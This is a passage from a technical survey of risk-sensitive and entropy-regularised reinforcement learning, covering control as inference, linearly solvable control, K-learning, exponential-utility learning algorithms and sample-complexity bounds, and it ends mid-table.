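The divergence contains the average of an exponential of this expression. The first integral is random. A second change of distribution removes it, and in doing so multiplies the control in the dynamics by β. With v = βu, the average becomes that of

exp(η(S + ½∫Rv² dt)), where R = λ/((1 + λη)σ²).

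This is the exponential criterion with a quadratic control cost, and the formula for R is the matching condition from the previous section. The condition arises because the control cost comes entirely from comparing P with P_0. In discrete time, the step cost can depend on the action in any way, because the log-probability term is added to it.

With several variables, the condition requires the control cost to be low in directions where the noise is strong and high where it is weak. If waves push a boat mainly sideways, for example, sideways thrust must have a lower control cost than forward thrust, which may not be true of real engines. The condition also ties R to η, so raising η at a fixed λ lowers the control cost as well as changing the risk sensitivity.

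The two problems are equivalent, but their optimal controls differ by a factor of 1 + λη. With R = σ = 1 and η = 0.5, the order is 2, so the control that minimises the divergence is half as large as the risk-sensitive one.

This result has exponential weights over trajectories but no Boltzmann policy over actions. *Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty* obtains such a policy by putting the log-probability term inside the exponential. The policy is proportional to exp(−q(x, u)/α), where q is the rate at which action u adds to the expected cost, plus a risk term. In the scalar case, the risk term is (η/2)σ²(∂V/∂x)². If the action does not affect σ, this term is the same for every action and cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Risk aversion then influences the policy only through the value function V.

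## Risk-seeking cases: inference, linear equations and exploration

Several well-known methods use a risk-seeking recursion, which corresponds to a controller with a negative η. Such a controller acts as if low-cost outcomes were more likely than they are, which seems like a poor basis for planning. Some of the methods get the recursion from probability theory, where it comes with a linear equation. Others use it deliberately to make an agent explore.

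### Control as inference

Control as inference turns the choice of actions into a question about conditional probability. In Levine's version, each step has a yes-or-no variable O_t, which equals 1 if the step is "optimal". Its probability depends on the cost:

P(O_t = 1 | x_t, u_t) = exp(−c_t(x_t, u_t)/α).

The terminal cost has a variable of the same kind. Costs must be nonnegative, or the formula would give probabilities above one. If costs are bounded below, adding a constant to every cost ensures this. The variables only encode costs as probabilities and do not represent events in the world. Suppose a controller picks its actions uniformly at random. We then ask which actions it probably took, given that every step was optimal.

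Let z_t(x, u) be the probability that all steps from t onward are optimal after action u in state x, and let z_t(x) be the same probability before the action is known. With n actions,

z_t(x, u) = exp(−c_t(x, u)/α) Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) z_{t+1}(x′),

z_t(x) = (1/n) Σ_u z_t(x, u).

By Bayes' rule, the posterior policy is π_t(u|x) = z_t(x, u)/(n z_t(x)). Earlier steps do not matter once x is known, because the process is Markov. Now set Q = −α log z(x, u) and V = −α log z(x). The two lines become

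Q_t(x, u) = c_t(x, u) − α log Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) exp(−V_{t+1}(x′)/α),

V_t(x) = −α log (1/n) Σ_u exp(−Q_t(x, u)/α).

This is the risk-sensitive soft Bellman equation with η = −1/α and a uniform reference policy.

In the running example at α = 1, the safe action is optimal with probability exp(−4), or 0.018, and the gamble with probability 0.7 + 0.3 exp(−10), or 0.700. The posterior policy therefore gambles 97.5 per cent of the time. If losing cost 1,000 instead of 10, the gamble would cost 300 on average and the MaxEnt policy would almost never take it, but the posterior policy's chance of gambling would change by less than one in a million. The posterior policy prefers any gamble with more than a 1.8 per cent chance of costing nothing to the safe action, however bad the gamble's other outcomes are.

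The reason is that conditioning on optimality changes the odds of the gamble as well as the actions. Given that the controller gambled and the result was optimal, the probability that it lost is 0.00002 instead of 0.3, and the policy is suited to those altered odds. Levine describes this as an agent that assumes it can influence the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones, and warns that such policies can lead to disastrous outcomes.

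Discounting makes the problem worse. Levine represents a discount factor δ as a chance of 1 − δ, at every step, that the process ends with no further cost. In the optimistic recursion, a sure future cost of V then counts as

−α log(δ exp(−V/α) + 1 − δ).

At δ = 0.99 and α = 1, a future cost of 100 counts as 4.6, whereas ordinary discounting would count it as 99. The controller in effect relies on the 1% chance that it will never incur the cost.

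### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy is to let the conditioning change only the actions. The distribution of trajectories given optimality is the target distribution p* from the earlier matching problem. Levine chooses the policy π to minimise D(p^π‖p*), where p^π is the distribution that π produces under the true dynamics. As before, minimising this KL divergence leads to the MaxEnt objective, so the policy gambles with probability 0.731, and this probability depends on the size of the loss. This method is called variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a simpler family.

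Bhole and colleagues point out that reversing the divergence, to minimise D(p*‖p^π), returns the posterior policy, even though p^π still uses the true dynamics. The reversed divergence averages over trajectories drawn from p*, which are nearly all lucky. Fixing the dynamics therefore removes the optimism only if the average is over trajectories drawn from p^π, which are the ones the controller will experience.

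According to Bhole and colleagues, it was long unclear which control objective the posterior policy optimises. Ito and Kashima obtain the policy as the limit of their log-probability problem as η falls to −1/α. Bhole and colleagues obtain it directly from their two-penalty problem. When the two penalties have equal weight, the controller and its helper together choose the trajectory distribution q that minimises E_q[C] + α D(q‖p_0), where p_0 is the distribution under random actions. The solution is p*.

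One can also drop the random starting policy and look for the policy that makes optimality most likely. This means maximising E[exp(−C/α)], which is ordinary risk-seeking control with η = −1/α and no regularisation. The expectation–maximisation algorithm solves this problem by using each solution as the next reference policy, as in the earlier scheme. In the running example, the chance of gambling rises from 0.5 to 0.975 to 0.9993, and approaches one with further iterations.

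### When the recursion is linear

The posterior calculation has a practical attraction, because its equation for z contains no minimum and no logarithm. For general η, substituting z = exp(−V/α) into the recursion gives

z_t(x) = (1/n) Σ_u exp(−c_t(x, u)/α) (Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) z_{t+1}(x′)^{−ηα})^{−1/(ηα)}.

The two powers disappear if ηα = −1, and they cancel for any η if each action has only one possible next state. In both cases the new values are a fixed weighted sum of the old ones. Ito and Kashima note that the deterministic case also covers MaxEnt control, which they had not seen stated explicitly before.

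Unrolling the linear equation gives

z_0(x) = E_0[exp(−C/α)],

where the average E_0 runs over trajectories that start in x and take random actions. This is called a path integral, after a similar sum over paths in quantum mechanics. It means that a computer can estimate the value of a state by simulating forward many times in parallel, without working backward from the horizon.

The estimate can be very poor, though, when good trajectories are rare. Suppose that one random trajectory in a million costs 0 and the rest cost 20. At α = 1 the true value is V = 13.8, almost entirely because of the rare trajectory. A thousand simulations will most likely miss it and give an estimate of 20.

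Linearity also lets a controller combine solutions. Suppose a robot may finish at either of two doors and has already solved the problem for each door separately, with the same step costs. The solution for "either door" is the sum of the two z functions. If these equal exp(−2) and exp(−3) at the robot's current position, the best policy there mixes the first door's policy with weight 0.73 and the second's with weight 0.27. Bhole and colleagues prove this for any terminal cost whose exponential exp(−c_T/α) splits into such a sum, and show that the result requires equal weights on the two penalties.

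### Controllers that really can change the odds

The linear equation is older than control as inference. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2005) derived it in continuous time, and Emanuel Todorov's *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* derived it in discrete time. In both, the controller minimises an ordinary expected cost and is not risk-seeking. The equation is the same because these controllers can actually change the probabilities of outcomes in the way the posterior policy wrongly assumes it can.

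Todorov's controller does not choose from a list of actions. It chooses the distribution q of the next state directly. Left alone, the system moves according to passive dynamics p_0, and the controller pays a state cost s(x) plus α D(q‖p_0(·|x)) for changing them. It cannot reach a next state that the passive dynamics rule out, as Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, spells out. By the variational formula for negative η, the best choice is q ∝ p_0 exp(−V/α), and the values satisfy

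z(x) = exp(−s(x)/α) Σ_{x′} p_0(x′|x) z(x′).

Suppose the passive dynamics are the gamble, which has a 0.3 chance of costing 10 and otherwise costs nothing. At α = 1, Todorov's controller nearly eliminates the bad outcome for a total cost of 0.36, almost all of it control cost. A controller that cannot change the probabilities has an average cost of 3. Whether 0.36 is the right answer depends on whether the real system can change the probabilities at that control cost.

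The method can still approximate standard problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Let the passive dynamics be a random walk with at most d choices at each node, and let each step cost 1. Forcing the walk along a given path adds at most α log d to the cost of each step, so the value lies between the shortest path length ℓ and ℓ(1 + α log d). With d = 4 and α = 0.01, the error is at most 1.4 per cent.

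Kappen's controller acts on a noisy system in continuous time. The system's own dynamics and the state cost can take almost any form, but the control must push in the same directions as the noise and have a quadratic cost. For the scalar system dx = f(x)dt + u dt + σ dw with control cost Ru²/2, the earlier matching condition reduces to Rσ² = α at η = 0, and the expected control cost is then α times the KL divergence between controlled and uncontrolled trajectories. Tilting such a system changes only its drift, so some control achieves the tilted distribution exactly. Kataoka and colleagues therefore call this kind of control inherently risk-neutral, and they extended it with Rényi divergence for that reason.

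Since R stays fixed, α rises with the noise, and *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, another of Kappen's papers, accordingly treats noise as a temperature. Above a critical level of noise, the best control can change in kind. For example, suppose that f = 0 and R = 1, and that the system must end at either +1 or −1. With time s remaining, z is proportional to the sum of two bell curves, one centred on each target, and the best control is

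u = (tanh(x/(σ²s)) − x)/s.

Near x = 0, tanh(y) is close to y. The control therefore pushes the system back towards the middle when σ²s is above 1, and away from it when σ²s is below 1. Early on, the noise may still carry the system to either side, so choosing a target then would waste effort. With no noise, the controller heads for the nearer target at once.

*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) describes how engineers used the idea, first for robot learning and then in model predictive path integral control. That method simulates many randomly perturbed plans, averages them with weights exp(−C/α), executes the first part of the averaged plan, and then replans.

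Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, extend the discrete theory to other attitudes to risk. Their controller also chooses the next-state distribution, but minimises an exponential criterion, and a Rényi divergence that depends on η replaces the KL cost of control. With the temperature set to 1, the recursion becomes

V(x) = s(x) + (1/(η − 1)) log Σ_{x′} p_0(x′|x) exp((η − 1)V(x′)),

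which is linear in exp(−(1 − η)V). The controller thus obtains the value that someone with risk parameter η − 1 would assign to the passive system. For the gamble, this is 0.36 at η = 0, 0.71 at η = 0.5, 3 at η = 1 and 8.80 at η = 2. At η = 1 the linear equation is simply the passive average, and above that the imagined adversary outweighs the controller.

Linear equations are thus possible for risk-averse controllers too. But the control cost also changes with η, so controllers with different values of η differ partly because their cost functions differ. Dvijotham and Todorov defend this choice partly by showing that it agrees with the usual scaling of the KL cost when the distributions are normal with equal covariance. Ito and Kashima raise the more basic objection that in most systems a controller cannot set the transition distribution freely.

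| Method | What the controller is assumed to change | What makes the equation linear |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt control | its own action probabilities | deterministic dynamics |
| Control as inference (posterior policy) | its action probabilities and, in imagination, the odds of each next state | ηα = −1 |
| Kappen | the drift, in the directions where noise acts | a quadratic control cost matched to the noise |
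| Todorov | the whole next-state distribution | a KL cost of control |
| Dvijotham and Todorov | the whole next-state distribution | a Rényi cost of control tied to η |

### K-learning: optimism about what is unknown

So far the agent has known the model, and its only uncertainty has been about random outcomes. An agent that is still learning is also uncertain about the model. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, illustrates the difference with a biased coin. More flips narrow down the probability of heads, but the next flip stays as random as before. Uncertainty about the model, which data can remove, is called epistemic.

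Risk-seeking is easier to defend when uncertainty is epistemic than when it comes from chance. An agent that overestimates an untried action will try it, see the result and correct its estimate. But if the agent favours a gamble whose odds it already knows, it can keep losing indefinitely because it has no mistaken estimate to correct.

O'Donoghue's algorithm, K-learning, applies exponential utility to the agent's beliefs about the true optimal values. Let Q*(u) be the unknown value of action u, and let E average over the agent's beliefs. With risk parameter η = −1/τ, the certainty equivalent of Q*(u) is

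K(u) = −τ log E[exp(−Q*(u)/τ)].

K(u) is never above the expected value, and it falls further below it the less the agent knows about the action. O'Donoghue's aim is to bound the regret, which is the extra cost compared with always acting optimally. For this one needs a lower bound on the expected cost of the best action. By Jensen's inequality,

E[min_u Q*(u)] ≥ −τ log E[max_u exp(−Q*(u)/τ)].

The largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum, so the right-hand side is at least

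−τ log Σ_u E[exp(−Q*(u)/τ)] = −τ log Σ_u exp(−K(u)/τ).

This is a soft minimum of the K values. By the one-step MaxEnt result, it equals the minimum of Σ_u π(u)K(u) − τH(π) over policies π, attained by π(u) ∝ exp(−K(u)/τ). The Boltzmann temperature is τ because the sum leaves the exponent from the utility function unchanged. O'Donoghue calls τ the risk parameter, so the risk parameter equals the temperature in that paper. In terms of η, the temperature is 1/|η|.

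The randomness comes from replacing the maximum with a sum. An agent that simply chose the action with the best certainty equivalent would be deterministic, like any other controller with exponential utility. What the Boltzmann policy gains is a regret bound. Subtracting the lower bound from the policy's expected cost shows that its expected regret in one step is at most

Σ_u π(u)(E[Q*(u)] − K(u)) + τH(π).

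If the beliefs about every action are normal with standard deviation s, the first term is s²/(2τ) and the second is at most τ log n. The sum of the first term and this bound is smallest at τ = s/√(2 log n), where it equals s√(2 log n). As the agent learns, s shrinks, so the temperature should fall. O'Donoghue's schedule lowers it roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes. An alternative finds the best temperature before each episode by convex optimisation.

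With several steps, the K values follow a soft Bellman equation with an ordinary average over next states. The only change is a discount on the cost of each action,

(σ² + h²)/(2τ(m + 1)),

where m is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, h is the number of steps remaining afterwards, and σ measures the initial uncertainty about average rewards. The recursion is therefore optimistic about the unknown and neutral about luck. Without the discount, it is soft Q-learning.

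For S states, n actions, episodes of T steps and N steps in total, O'Donoghue proves that the expected regret is at most of order

T^{3/2} √(SnN),

up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than order √(TSnN) on every problem, so the bound is within a factor of T of the best possible. Because regret grows as √N, the average regret per step falls to zero. The guarantee averages over environments drawn from the agent's prior, so it promises nothing about one particular environment. It also assumes that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, that beliefs about them sharpen at least as fast as normal ones, and that the prior over transitions has a standard form (a Dirichlet distribution). The proof covers an agent that maintains an explicit model and solves it afresh in each episode.

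### A criticism of control as inference

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that control as inference leaves out the inference a learning agent most needs, which is its own probability that an action is the best one. Control as inference computes its "probability of optimality" from average costs, so it assigns the same value to a well-understood action and an untried one with the same expected cost.

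Their main example has one unknown action. In cost terms, action 1 costs −1, action 2 costs either −2 or +2 with equal probability, and all the others cost −0.999. Trying action 2 once settles the question for good. An agent that does so at once has an expected regret of 1.5, because half the time it pays 3 more than it had to. Soft Q-learning, however, sees an expected cost of 0 and a crowd of better-looking alternatives. With 100 actions, the chance of choosing action 2 on the first try is:

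| Temperature | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.00007 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 0.991 |

Lowering the temperature makes soft Q-learning ignore the unknown action and makes K-learning try it. O'Donoghue and colleagues report a regret of at most 2.2 for K-learning, regardless of the number of actions. Thompson sampling, which draws a possible world from the agent's beliefs and acts optimally for that world, has a regret of 2. Soft Q-learning's regret grows in proportion to the number of actions, even at the best temperature.

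A second test, DeepSea, requires a long run of correct choices. The agent starts at the top left of a square grid, drops one row at each step and moves left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner. On a grid with 20 rows, an agent that moves at random goes right every time in about one in a million episodes. The time soft Q-learning took to learn grew exponentially with the size of the grid, while K-learning and Thompson sampling scaled well. The pattern was the same when small neural networks replaced the tables.

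These problems are small and designed to make exploration hard. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on control as inference do very well where exploration is not the bottleneck, and they leave open how K-learning would scale to large tasks. Their argument counts against the idea that a Boltzmann policy explores well simply because it is random. It does not affect Levine's derivation for a known model, where there is nothing to explore.

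### Rare good answers from language models

A language model that answers mathematics problems faces a similar difficulty, since correct answers to the hardest problems may turn up only once in many attempts. Let p be the model's chance of a correct answer to some prompt, with a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p over prompts. A risk-seeking exponential objective, applied to each prompt separately, maximises the average of

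(1/|η|) log(1 + p(exp(|η|) − 1)).

The ordinary objective gives a small increase in p the same weight at every value of p. At η = −5, the risk-seeking objective gives the same increase 30 times as much weight on a prompt with p = 0.01 as on one with p = 0.5. For very large |η|, the weight becomes nearly proportional to 1/p, and training then maximises the average of log p, the log-likelihood of a correct answer.

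The objective matters because a model has limited capacity and training time and cannot always identify the correct answer, even though the objective does not change which answer to a prompt is best. Suppose the model can either give a partial answer that always scores 0.3 or attempt a full solution that scores 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The partial answer has the higher average score, but at η = −5 the full attempt has a certainty equivalent of 0.55, so the objective favours the attempt. That is sensible if a checker can pick out the best of many attempts, since ten independent tries succeed at least once with probability 0.65. It is a bad choice if the user sees only one answer, because that answer would score 0 nine times in ten.

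## Learning risk-sensitive policies from samples

A controller that knows the transition probabilities can solve the risk-sensitive Bellman equation directly, but a learning agent sees only sampled transitions. The logarithm in the equation makes learning from these samples harder than in the risk-neutral case.

### The logarithm of a sample average

Suppose an agent has observed n costs c_1, …, c_n of the same gamble. The natural estimate of the gamble's risk-adjusted cost is

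(1/η) log((exp(ηc_1) + … + exp(ηc_n))/n).

The sample average inside the logarithm is right on average. Its logarithm is not, because the logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the estimate is too low on average when η is positive. With a single sample the logarithm simply undoes the exponential, and the estimate is the observed cost itself. For the gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, these are the average estimates:

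| Samples per estimate | Average estimate at η = 0.1 | Average estimate at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 4.81 |
| 10 | 4.02 | 8.46 |
| exact value | 4.157 | 8.80 |

For negative η the estimate is too high on average, so in both cases the bias is towards the mean. An agent that updates V from one observed next state at a time, as soft Q-learning does, therefore converges to the risk-neutral values. Longer training does not help, because every target has the same bias.

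Rare outcomes cause a second problem. Suppose the cost is 10 once in a thousand times and is otherwise zero, and η = 1. The exact risk-sensitive value is 3.14. With a hundred samples, the estimate is zero nine times in ten because the bad outcome never appears. If it appears once, the estimate is 5.40. Estimating the value to within about 0.1 takes roughly 91,000 samples, compared with ten for estimating the average cost to the same precision.

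Sadana and colleagues find that the underestimate can remain large even with many samples. They compute a correction by fitting a distribution to the data and drawing new samples from it. Fitting by maximum likelihood did not correct enough, so they choose the distribution to account for the bias from tail events. Santos and colleagues study an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with costs between −R and R. They prove that their algorithm's average estimate after n choices is within order exp(2ηR)/√n of the best action's risk-adjusted cost. The 1/√n rate is standard, but the bound grows exponentially with the risk parameter η.

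### Averaging exponentials

One remedy is to average first and take the logarithm only at the end. Let W_t(x, u) = exp(ηQ_t(x, u)), with η positive. The multiplicative form of the Bellman equation is then

W_t(x, u) = exp(ηc_t(x, u)) Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) min_{u′} W_{t+1}(x′, u′).

This is linear in the transition probabilities, so for given values at the next step a single transition provides an unbiased target. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, build two algorithms on it. One takes the plain average of the targets from all past visits to a state and action. The other updates a running average, much like Q-learning:

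W(x, u) ← (1 − a)W(x, u) + a exp(ηc) min_{u′} W(x′, u′),

where a is the step size. Choosing an action does not require the logarithm, since the action with the lowest W also has the lowest Q. Both algorithms also subtract a bonus from W for actions they have rarely tried, which makes those actions look cheaper and encourages exploration.

When η is close to zero, every W is close to one. Ito and Kashima avoid this in their actor-critic algorithm by using the rescaled exponential from earlier,

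T_η(v) = (exp(ηv) − 1)/η.

Averages of T_η are still linear in the transition probabilities.

### Choosing a loss for a neural network

When there are too many states for a table, the agent trains a neural network to predict V. The obvious loss is the squared difference between exp(ηV(x)) and the exponential of the target c + V(x′). The correct V minimizes this loss, but *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) points out that it weights errors unevenly. For a small prediction error d, the loss is proportional to exp(2ηV)d², so the same error counts more in states with high costs. At η = 1, adding a constant 10 to every total cost multiplies the loss by 485 million, although by the shift property the constant should make no difference.

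They recommend a loss that depends only on the error d, the target minus the prediction:

(exp(ηd) − ηd − 1)/η².

It comes from the Itakura–Saito divergence, which engineers have long used in audio processing, and an earlier paper had already applied it to value functions. To see that it is correct, set the derivative with respect to V to zero. The average of exp(η(target − V)) must equal one, so V is the log-average-exponential of the target. The corresponding update for a table is

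V(x) ← V(x) + a(exp(ηd) − 1)/η.

For the gamble at η = 0.1, a prediction of 4.157 falls by 3.40a when the cost is 0 and rises by 7.94a when the cost is 10. These costs occur with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so the expected change is zero.

Udovichenko and colleagues compare the Itakura–Saito loss with the squared exponential loss and with a third loss that is correct only if the targets are normally distributed. They report that the Itakura–Saito loss did best in their tests, which include trading and hedging problems with known solutions and a larger combinatorial problem. This loss removes the dependence on the level of costs but keeps an exponential of the error, so at η = 1 a target 10 above the prediction still produces a step of about 22,000a.

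### Policy gradients

An agent can also adjust the parameters θ of its policy directly. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on θ. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

∇E[exp(ηC)]/η = (1/η) E[exp(ηC) Σ_t ∇log π(u_t|x_t)].

The sum has an average of zero, so subtracting 1 from the exponential does not change the result. The weight on each trajectory is then T_η(C), which approaches the total cost C as η goes to zero, as in the standard policy gradient. In the running example, the weights for winning the gamble, playing safe and losing the gamble are 0, 4.9 and 17.2 at η = 0.1. At η = 1 they are 0, 53.6 and 22,025, so lost gambles carry almost all the weight in a batch.

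For log-probability regularisation, Ito and Kashima add the terms α log π(u_t|x_t) to the cost in the exponent, which gives the gradient an extra factor of 1 + ηα. This factor is zero at ηα = −1, the lower limit found earlier.

In the risk-neutral gradient, we can leave costs from before step t out of the weight on the action at step t, because the action cannot change them. In the risk-sensitive gradient, these costs multiply the weight instead of adding to it, so leaving them out changes the gradient. The formula in Ito and Kashima's paper omits them. If the policy can choose separately in every state and at every step, this only rescales the gradient of each choice. A neural network policy shares parameters across states, so the omission changes how much each state contributes to the gradient.

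Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, give a form of the gradient that handles these earlier costs correctly. It averages over the states that the policy would visit under tilted dynamics, which for a risk-averse agent are the imagined adversary's. For a deterministic policy u = μ(x), the exponential of Q disappears, and the gradient of the certainty equivalent is the tilted average of

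∇_θ μ(x) ∇_u Q(x, u), evaluated at u = μ(x).

This is much more stable numerically, but the agent cannot sample states from the tilted dynamics. Granados and Pacheco instead average over stored experience without reweighting it. They prove that a small enough step of this kind still improves a policy that has separate parameters for each state, but their proof does not cover neural networks.

### Risk-sensitive soft actor-critic

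Ito and Kashima's 2024 algorithm changes soft actor-critic as little as possible. It trains one network so that T_η(Q(x, u) − c) matches the average of T_η(V(x′)), and another so that T_η(V(x)) matches the average of

T_η(Q(x, u) + α log π(u|x)).

The actor then lowers this second average. Because the averages are linear, single samples give unbiased gradients, and the usual soft actor-critic techniques, such as replay buffers and double Q-networks, still apply. As η goes to zero, the algorithm becomes standard soft actor-critic.

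Their experiment uses a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing upright. They trained policies with a pendulum of length 1.0 and tested them without retraining at lengths of 1.25 and 1.5. The policies performed about equally well at the original length. At the new lengths, policies with larger η lost less performance, and risk-seeking policies lost more. The distribution of costs hardly changed for η = 0.02, whereas the distribution for standard soft actor-critic developed a second peak at high costs at length 1.5.

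The cause of this difference is unclear. Apart from its random starting position, the simulated pendulum is deterministic, and by Ito and Kashima's theorem the optimal regularised policy is then the same for every admissible η. The difference must therefore come from the training process or from the limited range of policies that the network can represent. Ito and Kashima also tested only one selected policy for each η, so chance may have played a part.

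Learning failed altogether when |η| exceeded 0.03, because the gradients contain factors such as exp(ηQ). The usable range of η depends on the scale of the costs, and Ito and Kashima note that other exponential-utility methods have the same problem.

### Working with logarithms

Granados and Pacheco's algorithm, rsEAC, tries to fix the instability more directly. To show how predicting W itself goes wrong, they first train a network to do so in CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, with risk parameters of ±0.1 and ±1. In the risk-averse cases the predictions and gradients shrink almost to zero, and in the risk-seeking cases they become orders of magnitude too large. Only one of the four settings leads to an optimal policy.

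In rsEAC, the network predicts the logarithm of W instead. Let L be its prediction and Y the logarithm of the target. The gradient of the squared exponential loss contains the factor

exp(L)(exp(L) − exp(Y)),

which equals exp(L + max(L, Y)) times a number between −1 and 1. Only the first part can overflow, so the algorithm subtracts a constant from its exponent, which rescales the gradient, and clips what is still too large. All four CartPole settings then lead to optimal policies. CartPole is deterministic, so this is a test of numerical stability and not of attitude to risk.

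Dividing the same factor by exp(2L) gives 1 − exp(Y − L), which is the gradient of the Itakura–Saito loss up to a constant, so the two methods are closely related. Clipping may make the values less accurate, however, because it limits the influence of the largest exponentials. These come from rare high costs, which a risk-averse agent most needs to learn about.

The rsEAC algorithm has a deterministic actor and no entropy term, so it has no Boltzmann policy. It also puts a discount factor δ inside the exponential while holding η fixed, so its target corresponds to the recursive criterion with risk parameter δη, not to the exponential criterion on the total discounted cost.

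In one experiment, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid with a cliff. Each move costs 1, falling costs 10, and with probability 0.2 the agent moves to a random neighbouring square. The experiment uses a table of exponentiated values and omits the stabilising steps. At η = 1 the agent takes a long route away from the cliff, and at η = −1 it takes the shortest route along the edge. At η = 10 the values explode and the agent never reaches its goal, so this instability can occur even without neural networks.

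The main experiments use three simulated robots: Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each robot earns a reward for speed in either direction, but on one side of the track the reward includes normally distributed noise, with standard deviation 10 for Swimmer and HalfCheetah and 7 for Ant. Over ten random seeds, rsEAC mostly avoided the noisy region and had average returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. It did better on all three tasks than R-AC, an earlier exponential actor-critic by Noorani, Mavridis and Baras. Its final performance was similar to that of mean-variance policy iteration, which penalises the variance of rewards, on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, and better on Ant.

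The comparison with R-AC is good evidence that the stabilising steps help. The tasks are an easy test of risk aversion, because the noise has mean zero and the robot can go the other way. The robot can avoid risk without raising its average cost, so the results do not show how well the algorithm trades a higher average cost for a lower risk. Granados and Pacheco warn that their remedies may not stabilise learning in every setting and that the risk parameter needs tuning for each task.

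### How much data learning needs

Even with better numerical methods, an agent needs enough data to observe rare failures. Suppose each episode has 20 steps, and a failure at the start adds 1 to the cost of every step, which is otherwise zero. Let η = 0.5 and let the probability of failure be exp(−10), or about one in 22,026. The average of exp(ηC) is then about 2, half of it due to failures, and the certainty equivalent is about 1.39, compared with zero if failure were impossible. Failures raise the average cost by less than 0.001, but the agent needs about 22,000 episodes on average to see one.

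Lower-bound proofs use the same idea. In *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, Essakine and Vernade (2026) construct a problem in which an agent has to leave a waiting state at the right time, follow the right path through a tree and take the right action at the end. For a risk-averse agent, every choice fails with probability roughly exp(−ηT), and the right one fails slightly less often, so the agent has to observe many failures to find it.

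Most earlier results concern regret, the total amount by which an agent's certainty equivalents over K episodes fall short of the optimum. They apply to the exponential criterion on the total cost, with a fixed horizon of T steps, no discounting and step costs that vary by at most 1. Here η is the absolute value of the risk parameter. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that regret must grow at least like exp(ηT/2) times √K. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) corrects that bound and adds a lower bound for risk-seeking agents that also grows with the numbers of states and actions, but has the smaller exponent ηT/6. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) proves a similar bound for risk-averse agents, with exponent ηT/3. Its criterion is recursive,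 but coincides with the criterion on the total cost because there is no discounting.

The algorithms from 2020 had a much worse guarantee, with an exponent of order ηT². Fei and colleagues traced the square to the analysis. In terms of V, the bound on an error can grow by a factor of exp(ηT) at each of T steps. In terms of W, it grows only by the exponential of that step's cost, so over the whole episode the factor is at most exp(ηT). They also make the exploration bonus smaller at later steps, where less cost remains. With S states and n actions, the regret of their version of Q-learning is at most of order

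((exp(ηT) − 1)/(ηT)) √(T³SnK),

up to logarithmic factors, once K is large enough.

This left a factor-of-two gap in the exponent. Regret of order exp(ηT)√K over K episodes means an average shortfall of order exp(ηT)/√K per episode, so reducing the shortfall to ε takes about exp(2ηT)/ε² episodes. Lower bounds suggest only exp(ηT)/ε². For ηT = 10, exp(2ηT) is about 485 million and exp(ηT) is about 22,026.

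Essakine and Vernade close the gap for an agent that explores for as long as it needs and then has to name a policy within ε of the best. For small ε, the number of episodes is of order

SnT exp(ηG)/(η²ε²),

where G is the largest total reward possible in an episode, which is at most T. Their lower and upper bounds agree up to logarithmic factors, with an extra constant for risk-seeking agents. The exponential growth is therefore a property of the problem in the worst case. It hardly matters if ηG is below 1, but the criterion is then only mildly risk-sensitive on the scale of an episode's total.

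### Data for the recursive discounted criterion

Two papers give the corresponding results for the recursive criterion with discount factor δ, where 1/(1 − δ) replaces the horizon. Both papers assume a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. Their algorithm draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated model.

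*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, which first appeared in June 2025, proves that, ignoring non-exponential factors, the algorithm needs at most about exp(2η/(1 − δ)) samples and any algorithm needs at least about exp(η/(1 − δ)). In October 2026, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* reduced the exponent in the upper bound to η/(1 − δ) for the same algorithm.

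The improvement comes from a better bound on the variance. The exponentiated values lie between m = exp(−η/(1 − δ)) and 1, after rescaling if necessary. Because the algorithm takes a logarithm, we need to bound the error relative to the mean h. The variance is at most (1 − h)(h − m), which is small when h is close to m because nearly all the values must then be close to m too. Dividing this bound by h² gives at most (1 − m)²/(4m), so about 1/m samples are enough. A cruder argument, which combines the largest possible variance with the smallest possible mean, requires about 1/m² samples.

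A gap remains between the bounds, but it is only polynomial in 1/(1 − δ). For learning the values, it is of order 1/(1 − δ)². Essakine and Vernade's proof does not carry over to this criterion, because exponentiating the recursive equation gives

W(x, u) = exp(ηc(x, u)) (Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) min_{u′} W(x′, u′))^δ,

and the power δ means that the equation is no longer linear in the transition probabilities.

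| Work | Criterion | Measure | Exponent in the lower bound | Exponent in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* | total cost | regret | ηT/2 | of order ηT² |
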